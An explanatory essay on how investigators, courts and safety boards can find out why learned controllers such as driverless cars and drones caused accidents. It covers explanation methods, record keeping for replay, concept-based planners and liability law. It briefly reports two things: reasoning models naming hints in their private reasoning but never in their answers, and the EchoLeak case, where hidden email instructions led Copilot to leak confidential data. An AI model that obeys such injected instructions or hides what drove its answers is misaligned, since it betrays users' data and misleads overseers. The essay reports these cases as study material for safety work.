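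*Lie to Me* (2026) applied this kind of test to a range of reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases according to one automatic judge and 82.6% according to another, so the measurement is uncertain. The gap between the models' private reasoning and their final answers was much larger than the gap between the judges. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers, so an investigator who had only the answers would have missed the hint.

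*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* gives the best reply, which is that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Written reasoning leaves things out, but the steps it includes may still have produced the answer. After an accident, a stated reason that omits a factor may therefore be incomplete, but the omission does not prove it false.

### Who chooses the method?

After an accident, the company that built the controller often produces the explanation and has an interest in its conclusion. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish this situation from debugging, where everyone wants the true answer. They applied four standard explanation methods to one prediction about one person and got four different explanations. One method gave great weight to the first of twelve facts about the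 person, while another ranked the ninth highest. A provider can therefore influence the explanation without saying anything false, by choosing the method, its settings, the comparison data or the exact shape of the model's decision rule.

Their example used a table of personal data, but Mahale's results suggest that explanations of circuits leave similar room for choice. A company that wanted to place the behaviour in GPT-2's early layers could have chosen from 3,620 defensible analyses, and an opponent who wanted to place it in the late layers could have chosen from 3,299. Mahale guarded against this by fixing the settings and the rule for writing statements before running the main analysis. Opposing experts could do the same, or an independent examiner could choose the settings and the rule for them. Bordt and colleagues would go further and test the system's decisions directly instead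 of its explanations, which for a controller means using replay.

### Three checks before an explanation counts as evidence

Take the claim that the driving system LAV stopped in the roundabout because the red truck resembled a red traffic light. Before investigators rely on it, it should pass three checks:

1. **It predicts the effect of an intervention.** If the claim is right, repainting the truck grey should let the car continue. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this requirement exact: the predicted and observed effects must agree within a stated tolerance, for a stated set of changes. The network must also have trained on inputs or internal states of the altered kind. A grey truck meets that condition better than a grey square pasted over a red one. For wording attached to a network's internal state, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*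 (2026) shows why this check matters. A second network may rebuild the activations accurately from a description even if part of the description is false, but that part will give wrong predictions when somebody alters the activations.
2. **It holds on unseen cases.** Red vans and buses at other junctions should also raise LAV's estimate that it ought to brake, and investigators should write down that prediction before they run the test. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that a circuit can change substantially when researchers swap in different examples of the same thing. Where the true cause is known, the explanation should also name it, which MIND's notes on failed robot tasks usually did not.
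3. **It beats a random control.** Repainting a random part of the scene should not have the same effect as repainting the truck. For an account of the network's internal activity, the control is a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual statistics found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, from which a simple probe could still extract some information about whether film reviews were positive. For a written reason, the control is meaningless text. ORION's reason for braking fails this check, because repeating "depicts" shortened the planned path even more.

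## What must be kept for a later investigation?

To find out whether the red truck's colour made LAV brake, investigators would have to change the colour in the recorded scene and run LAV again. They can do that only if someone has kept the scene and a working copy of LAV as it was at the time. The law requires little of this to be kept, so investigators depend largely on what companies choose to keep. The table lists what investigators need for replay and internal examination, and the question they could not answer without each item.

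| Item to keep | Question left open by its loss |
|---|---|
| Sensor data exactly as the network received them | Would the controller have acted differently in a slightly different scene? |
| Weights | What did the network compute from the scene? |
| Code around the network, with its settings | Did the network's output cause the action, or did a hand-written rule such as LAV's braking threshold? |
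| The controller's memory at the start of the recording | Did something from earlier, such as a pedestrian now hidden behind a van, affect the action? |
| Random seeds | Why did the controller make this movement and not another that it might equally have made? |
| Arrival time of each message between parts | Did the planner disregard a detection, or did the detection arrive too late? |
| Calibration (each sensor's position, angle and lens settings) | Did the network misjudge a distance, or was a camera pointing slightly the wrong way? |
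| Processor model and supporting software | Does a mismatch between replay and log come from rounding or from the wrong files? |
| A link to the training data | Why did training produce a controller that computes in this way? |

Most of these items take up little space on each car, because a fleet usually shares them and the car need only record a version number. OpenVLA's seven billion weights, at two bytes each, come to 14 GB, which a company would store once per release. The company also needs to keep the training recordings and a list of which ones went into each version. If Pomerleau had forgotten which road he trained on, he could still have seen the large weights in the corners of the image, but he would not have known that they came from grass in the training images.

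Inputs are easy to overlook. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for one language model inserts the current date into its instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs disagreed on up to 37.6% of prompts, and a hardware difference appeared to be the cause. A car's controller might similarly depend on the clock, its map version or a setting the owner has changed.

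### Storing activations or recomputing them

The table leaves out activations, although they are the most direct evidence of what a network computed. Suppose a network has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 numbers for each of 300 positions (image patches, words and parts of the coming movement). At two bytes per number, one step takes

4,096 × 300 × 32 × 2 ≈ 79 million bytes, or 79 MB.

At ten steps a second, that is about 0.8 GB a second, or 2.8 TB an hour. This figure includes only the output of each layer, not the intermediate results inside it.

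Raw camera images are not much smaller than the controller's activations. Eight high-definition cameras, each producing 1920 × 1080 pixels at three bytes per pixel, generate about 0.5 GB a second at ten frames a second. For the 30 seconds before a collision, the images would take 15 GB and the activations 24 GB. A car could easily store both for that long, but not for every hour it drives.

The better reason to prefer the inputs is that, together with the weights, they can replace the activations, whereas the activations cannot replace them. If the controller has a memory *m*, each step takes the form

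(*yₜ*, *mₜ*) = *f*(*xₜ*, *mₜ*₋₁; θ)

A recorder has to save the network's memory only once, at the start of the stretch it keeps, because that memory and the later inputs determine all the later states. Investigators can also change the inputs and run the network again to see what it would have done, which stored activations can't show.

If the recorder used lossy compression, which discards detail to save space, investigators would recompute the activations from a slightly different image than the one the network received. The action would often be the same, but LAV brakes when its estimate exceeds 0.1, so a change from 0.101 to 0.099 would change the action from braking to not braking. A designer could compress the images first and give the network the decompressed version. The recording would then match what the network received, but the network's images would lose some quality and arrive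 after a short delay.

A software update can leave investigators without the weights that were in use at the time of the accident. If a car updates itself overnight after a crash and the company has deleted the old release, nobody can run the version listed in the log. Companies would need to block updates on a car that has crashed and keep every release for as long as someone might bring a claim. A robot that continues to learn after delivery has to save its weights whenever they change.

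### When the recomputed numbers differ

Even if investigators have the right files, a different processor may round numbers differently. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications of the kind that language models use on three models of NVIDIA graphics processor, with the same inputs and weights. When they used an existing method for reducing rounding differences, none of the seven results was identical on all three processors. Where the results from two processors differed, at least 88% of the output numbers were different, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

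Small rounding differences rarely matter, but they can change which of two nearly equal options a network selects. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model that always chose its most likely next word still gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs. Saving the random seed would not have prevented this because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes the random choices but not the rounding. On a shared server, rounding can also depend on how many other requests the processor is handling. This is a greater concern for a robot whose network runs in a data centre than for a car that does its own computing.

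Cooper and colleagues solved much of the problem by fixing the order of the additions in advance. All seven results then matched to the last bit on the three processors, and the method ran faster than the earlier remedy. It covers the multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation, but the results of other steps could still vary.

A recorder could also store a small fingerprint of the activations. Karvonen and colleagues propose making it with a fixed random projection, which reduces the activations to a much shorter list of numbers. An investigator who later reruns the network can compute the fingerprint again and compare the two, allowing for rounding. Fingerprints from just two tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a language model's operator had replaced the model with a copy whose weights were coarsely rounded.

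Existing fingerprints take 5 to 20 bytes per token. At 20 bytes for each of 300 positions, ten times a second, a controller would produce 60 kB of fingerprints a second, about 13,000 times less data than its full activations. After a crash, a matching fingerprint would be good evidence that investigators had the right weights, whereas a matching action alone would not. However, Karvonen and colleagues tested only language models. A dishonest operator could also compute a valid fingerprint for an invented record, so investigators would need proof of when the operator made the fingerprint.

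### What developers of AI agents should keep

The fullest proposal for what to retain concerns AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as shopping or writing software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from training and design. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. "Cognitive errors" are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term refers to visible faults in behaviour and does not assume that agents think like people.

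They recommend a short incident report backed by a much larger store of evidence. The report would give the exact version of the system, settings such as the random seed, and a log with private details removed. The developer would keep the complete, timestamped inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. It would also keep a change log for each new version, covering the training data, the training methods and the surrounding code. Investigators could ask for any of this.

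Ezell and colleagues argue that reconstructing an incident may require access to the model itself, in the same version and runtime environment, and that a severe enough incident could justify this access. They do not say how severe, but a death or serious injury would be a strong case. To protect the developer, investigators could work on its premises or use a special interface that shows them the model's internal activity.

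Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public notices describing the attack fit two explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized the difference and followed the commands anyway. Ezell and colleagues would examine Copilot's logs and written reasoning to decide between these explanations, though they accept that such reasoning does not always match the computation.

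Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a default period and extending it when someone opens an investigation or when the agent does risky work. In practice, developers keep logs for different lengths of time. When the paper was written, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Under agreements with some approved customers, it stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues also point out that companies unsure of their legal liability have a reason not to document incidents thoroughly.

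### Tampering, trade secrets and privacy

A company under investigation often holds the only copy of the evidence, so outsiders need to know that nobody has altered it. The usual tool is a hash, a short number computed from a file that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one bit of the file. If a car sends a hash of each record to an outside body as it drives, the company cannot later edit the record without detection. If the car also uses the previous hash to compute the next one, investigators can detect missing records. A hash takes about 32 bytes and reveals almost nothing about the record's contents. It proves only that the record has not changed since the car made it, so the record may still be wrong if the sensor was faulty.

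Escrow keeps old weights available even if the company deletes its own copy. The company deposits a copy of each release with an independent custodian, who hands it over under conditions agreed in advance, such as a fatal crash or the company's bankruptcy. Companies will worry about theft, since a competitor with the weights would have the product, but they could encrypt the deposited copy and leave the key with someone other than the custodian. Depositing only a hash of the weights would be safer for the company, but investigators would have nothing to run if the original disappeared.

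Replaying the controller's decision requires the original camera frames, but these show the faces, number plates and homes of people who never agreed to be recorded. Blurring faces before storage protects those people, but it changes the network's input in the part of the picture where a pedestrian is standing. A recorder could instead encrypt the original frames and delete them after a few days unless there has been a collision. Investigators would then blur only the copies they publish. However, if somebody reports an injury late, the frames may already have been deleted.

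Training data raise the same conflict over a longer period. If a company deletes recordings of old drives to protect the people in them, it may also delete the examples that would explain what the network learned.

### Building the reason into the controller

Engineers could avoid some of this work by designing controllers so that the labels they record are causes of their decisions. Rudin (2018) makes the general case for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that an explanation added afterwards has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model's predictions may rely on different features.

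Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%, and understanding the models helped the team find mistakes in the data. A rule list using only age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that US courts use. Rudin thinks companies resist such models partly because they can't charge much for three simple rules.

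The argument is strong against heat maps and other summaries, but it does not apply to replay, which runs the original controller. The evidence on accuracy also comes mainly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, and camera frames have no such columns. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision but argues that designers can still build in some interpretability.

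One way to do this is with a concept bottleneck. The network first converts its input *x* into a list of named concepts, *c* = *g*(*x*), and a second part computes the action from that list alone, *y* = *h*(*c*). A recorder placed between the two parts captures everything the second part receives, as it would in a strict modular pipeline.

Some controllers of this kind perform well. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes players built for nine Atari games. Each player starts with a list of objects, calculates relations such as distance and speed, and chooses a move with a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions that a person can read. The players scored about as well as ordinary networks, or better. The readable steps also helped expose a shortcut in Pong, where networks had learned to follow the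 opponent's paddle, which always follows the ball. When the researchers hid the opponent, an ordinary network could not catch the ball, although its heat maps had looked sensible.

However, Delfosse and colleagues took the objects' positions from the game itself, so their players did not have to recognise anything in an image. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) studied a task closer to driving a real car. It used 643 concepts to predict steering and following distance from recorded drives, with errors similar to those of black-box networks. But the experiments on causal confusion showed that predicting recorded drives well is weak evidence of driving well.

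### A concept-based planner on a test car

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, has driven a real vehicle. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes this joint project of MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. The team inserted a concept classifier into the middle of an existing learned planner. The classifier turns the planner's internal activity into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner uses them to choose a path. The team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled scenes and trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

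*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes, from Motional's side, a test in which the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. This explains the stops better than the cone does, but it does not identify what in the scene produced the false vehicle.

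In the other test, the car stopped for a cyclist it had correctly detected. CW-Net's labels showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. MIT News reports that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes. An ordinary log that recorded "cyclist" and then braking would have suggested that the planner was working.

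Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed by less than 1% from that of leading planners, and that the tests included public roads around Las Vegas. MIT News mentions testing the car only on a private track and using Las Vegas scenes in an online study. In both settings, the labels helped people predict what the car would do. Such predictions are useful to a safety driver, but an investigator needs to know whether the labels caused the action.

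Tomov says the concepts caused the car's decisions, because the planner acts only on them. Investigators could check this by replaying a particular stop with the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" set to zero and seeing whether the car drove on. Even if it did, the value might also have stood for something other than stopped vehicles.

### Information that leaks around the concepts

A concept value can carry information that its name does not describe, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to estimate the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second network then used those two numbers to decide whether the digit was odd or even. None of the digits was a 4 or a 5, so both concepts were always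 absent, and the second network should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time, because the probabilities varied with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5 and so carried some information about which digit it was.

When no cyclist is present, a car's value for "cyclist" might be 0.02 in daylight and 0.04 at dusk. The planner could learn to slow down at 0.04. A log that recorded both values as "no cyclist" would then omit the reason for slowing.

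Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make a network perform worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. It also warns that correcting a wrong concept in a leaky network can make the final answer worse.

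Designers can reduce leakage by passing on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image. Newer designs may leak less. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of leakage in its own design on two sets of small photographs, while an older design that passes on continuous values leaked strongly.

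Preventing leakage can make a network less accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two networks that identified bird species using only 22 named concepts. The one with little leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while the other, which also had 500 unnamed values, was right 73.3% of the time. No list of concepts will cover everything that can happen on a road, so preventing leakage in a car's controller might make its crashes easier to explain but also more frequent.

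Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be harmless if the extra information stays separate from the named concepts, so that changing a concept still has the expected effect. Training can encourage this by penalising mistakes that the network makes when it receives the correct concepts. With that penalty, the leaky network and the other network shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that an incomplete list of concepts can only partly explain a network's decisions.

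The difference matters to an accident investigator, though. In a network without leakage, the recorded concepts fully determine the action, even if the list omits something the network should have considered. If the network has 500 unnamed values, the reason for a swerve may lie entirely in them. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes robots with a similar unnamed channel, whose operators can correct a wrong concept but not an error in that channel.

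Investigators could test whether the swerve depended on the unnamed values if the recorder had saved those values or the inputs needed to recompute them. They would replace the unnamed values with ones from an uneventful moment, keep the named concepts as they were, and rerun the last part of the planner. If the planner still output a swerve, the named concepts would be enough to explain it. If it output a straight path, the swerve depended on the unnamed values, and investigators would have to examine them as they would any other activations.

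## Do courts and safety boards need the controller's reason?

Courts and safety boards can often do their work without tracing a swerve to particular values inside a network, which takes preserved files, expert time and usually the company's help. A court in a damages case has to decide who should pay for the harm, and a safety board has to recommend ways to prevent the next accident. Both need to know something about what caused the accident, but the most useful cause to identify may be well outside the network.

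### Judging a product by what it does

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, distinguish three routes to compensation:

- Under fault-based liability, the injured person has to prove that somebody caused the harm intentionally or carelessly.
- Under strict liability, it is enough to prove that the harm came from a danger for which somebody else is responsible.
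- Under product liability, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, even if the maker was careful.

Under EU law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court can often apply that test by looking at what the product did. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian who has been standing in plain view on a dry road at noon, the court could find the car defective without learning which parts of the image the network relied on.

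According to the legal publisher Chambers, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could count as defective if it belonged to a group with a much higher failure rate than normal, even without proof that the one in the patient was faulty. The same reasoning would suit learned controllers, because thousands of cars may run identical weights.

Many U.S. states let a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions in ordinary use. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

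The inference of a defect is much weaker when a car brakes slightly late for a cyclist who has swerved, because even a good driver might have hit the cyclist. The claimant then has to show what a safer car would have done. American claimants may need to identify a reasonable alternative design, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that this can be unfeasible for a complex AI system.

### The probable cause in Tempe

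In the Tempe crash, investigators had the software's labels, predicted paths and planned actions, but the NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works). The board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

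In six new recommendations, the board called for companies to submit safety assessments, for experts to review applications to test automated cars, and for Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. It did not ask Uber to find out why the label kept changing.

One of the NTSB's findings was that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations, including an inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path. The log still mattered because the board had to know that the software had failed in this way, but it did not have to know which sensor readings had produced each label. The system was still under development, so Uber should have expected failures and had other safeguards ready.

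A court could not simply adopt these conclusions, because the NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars using its accident reports as evidence in damages suits.

### Why the nearest technical cause may not help

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, makes the general argument that safety is a problem of control. Engineers, managers and regulators each have to keep the level below them within safe limits, so investigators should ask which limit was missing at each level and why people's decisions seemed sensible to them at the time. She says investigators usually trace a chain of events backwards from the harm instead. They have to stop somewhere, and they often stop at a broken part or a careless operator because that gives them something to replace or somebody to blame.

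An accident can happen even when every part works as specified. Leveson's example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines. The signal was normal, and the software met its written requirements. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe also worked as designed.

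On this view, the NTSB's probable cause is open to criticism because it puts the operator first. Leveson would ask why one person's attention was the last safeguard. The NTSB's contributing factors partly explain this, and they are more useful than an explanation of why the labels changed. Better labels would have helped with pedestrians pushing bicycles, but an attentive operator or a working emergency brake could also have dealt with faults nobody had discovered.

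The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, supports Leveson's argument but also shows its limits. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Leveson and Clark Turner, describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. An earlier model had one of the same software errors, but its hardware interlocks, independent devices that cut off the beam, stopped the error from harming anyone. Interlocks would have protected Therac-25 patients from that error even if nobody understood it. However, after one of the first overdoses, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault and guessed that a small switch was to blame. It redesigned that part of the machine and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but more overdoses followed.

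Radiotherapy machines and many robot arms can safely switch themselves off, but a car cannot always do so. The two fatal Tesla crashes on freeways showed that stopping in a traffic lane can be deadly, so an emergency system that brakes in every uncertain situation would create its own danger. Because cars have fewer safe fallbacks, engineers have more need to know what the controller gets wrong.

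### Rival causes on a delivery drone

Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a hypothetical accident in which the controller's reason does affect who pays. A delivery drone is landing in a garden on a cloudy, breezy day. A boy runs towards it from next door, and the drone fails to abort the landing. It hits him, loses stability and crashes into a parked car.

The obstacle detector may have missed the boy because small objects on the ground were mislabelled in its training data. The control system may have reacted too slowly in the wind. The operator may have let the delivery continue when the light worsened after take-off. Or an attacker may have jammed the drone's sensors or broken into its software. The responsible party could be the detector's supplier, the drone's manufacturer, the delivery company or the attacker, depending on the cause.

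Suppose the drone has a readable perception module that lists the moving obstacles it detects. If the boy is missing from the list, the family's expert can present that as evidence of a defect and may be able to presume that the defect caused the collision. If he is on the list, the expert examines the later stages, comparing the wind speed, the drone's height and its planned path with the target speed of each rotor.

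Suppose one opaque network converts the sensor readings directly into rotor commands, so the drone has no list to check. Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the expert might find correlations between possible causes and the accident, but it may be impossible to establish a clear causal link.

That conclusion is too pessimistic if the expert can run the network. It was drawn for an expert who has the recorded inputs, outputs and internal states, along with the technical documents, but does not rerun anything. With the weights, the expert could remove the boy from the recorded camera and lidar data, rerun the network and compare the rotor commands. If the commands stayed the same, his presence had not affected them. If his presence had made the drone begin to climb, but too late, the delay would need explaining. When a single company supplies the whole network, the family also has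 less need to separate a detection fault from a control fault.

Replay could show that false sensor readings led to the landing, but investigators would need other evidence, such as radio records, to trace those readings to an attacker.

The manufacturer might reply that the same drone would have aborted the landing safely in slightly different weather. Fernández Llorca and colleagues count this among the family's difficulties. But it could help the family, because people are entitled to expect a drone to avoid a child in any weather in which it is allowed to fly.

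### Repairs and foreseeable harm

Knowing the reason also helps engineers show that a repair has removed the fault. They can rerun the accident scene on the new software, but a pass may mean only that the network now handles that boy in that garden. If they know that the old network missed small objects on the ground in poor light, they can test the new one with crawling toddlers and dogs at dusk. Pomerleau fixed the Humvee's swerve only when he targeted the corners of the image, where he had found the fault.

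In a fault-based claim, the controller's reason may also affect whether the company should have foreseen the harm. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe another hypothetical case in which a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The supplier had recently raised the detector's confidence threshold for reporting an obstacle, because false alarms were leaving patches of street uncleaned. If that change caused the collision, the supplier had accepted more missed obstacles in exchange for cleaner streets, and could have predicted that some would be people. If vandals had put stickers on the banner to confuse the detector, the harm would be harder to foresee, unless the supplier knew of such attacks.

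A court would need to know what made the detector miss the stroller before it could decide between these accounts. Deciding what the supplier could foresee would require test results, earlier complaints and the reasons engineers gave for changing the threshold, which even a perfect description of the network's activations would not include.

### How EU law handles a missing explanation

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, expressly counts software as a product. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

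A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. This requirement is helpful, but it could lead the company to submit only a tidy heat map, so courts should also ask for the underlying recording.

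The directive then sets out when a court must presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| What the claimant or court has established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
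| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for learned controllers. The directive's explanatory recitals, as published by the Council of the EU, mention machine learning as a source of complexity and give the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant does not have to explain why the system's design makes proof difficult.

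The family of the boy hit by the drone might therefore need to show only that the network probably failed to respond to him. The manufacturer could counter with a replay in which the network did respond. The network's reason can still decide the case, but more of the work of finding it falls to the company, which has the weights.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never recorded the camera frames, or deleted the old weights before anyone made a claim, may have nothing to disclose. The recitals partly close this gap, since a court should presume a defect if the product had no means of logging its operation as EU or national law required. But few laws require the data needed for replay, so a company can meet its logging duties and still leave the network's decision unexplained.

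A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company has to identify the defect to use this defence, so it has a reason to investigate its own network. Member states may exclude the defence.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a car first sold that autumn remains under the 1985 rules even if it crashes years later. The directive also doesn't cover claims based on carelessness. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made those claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports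 that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In a Florida case, a jury reached a verdict even though the controller's reason was still unknown. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

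The two sides fought for years over data called the collision snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. In 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept it since the crash. Tesla proposed switching it on to see what it held, but the plaintiffs' technical expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the upload.

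Tesla then said that the data had been on its servers all along, although an Autopilot engineer testified that someone had probably deleted the copy in the company's central database. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

A video made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through the parked truck. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) adds that the car had also detected the stop sign and the edge of the road. The car gave no audible warning of these obstacles and never applied its emergency brakes.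 About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert and recorded no cause.

The detections therefore ruled out the explanation that the car had sensed nothing, but other explanations remained possible. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and about 66 seconds before the crash the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled emergency braking. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer did not conclude that the emergency brakes should have come on.

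The jury did not have to decide why Autopilot acted as it did. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the court had allowed two main theories of defective design: that drivers could switch Autopilot on along roads it was not designed for, and that the car did too little to keep drivers attentive. The driver, McGee, had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months. A strikeout disabled Autopilot because he had ignored warnings, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. Records of the warnings and strikeouts were good evidence for the second theory, and using them did not require interpreting a network's activations.

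On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla, objects that punitive damages are for outrageous conduct, while the trial concerned only strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. It says the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. The recovered data may also have influenced the jury in another way, because jurors who thought Tesla had hidden evidence might have judged the company more harshly. In its request for a new trial, Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant.

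Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending there. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

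Under the EU directive, a third party's contribution to an accident does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the directive had applied and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and might then have recovered part of it from McGee.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers doubt that people should value explanations of machines so highly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century with good evidence that it relieved pain but without knowing how. Medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a persuasive theory over a careful trial. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified trust or detecting discrimination, and can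 often reach those goals without it. On this view, a regulator should ask how often a controller has accidents before asking how it reaches its decisions.

That is sensible advice for approving a controller, but it is hard to follow because fatal crashes are so rare. If a car has a chance *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*pn*). For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p*, that chance has to fall to 5%, so *n* must be about 3/*p*. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) for an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A large fleet can drive that far, but an update may change the controller before it does, whereas aspirin stays the same from one trial to the next.

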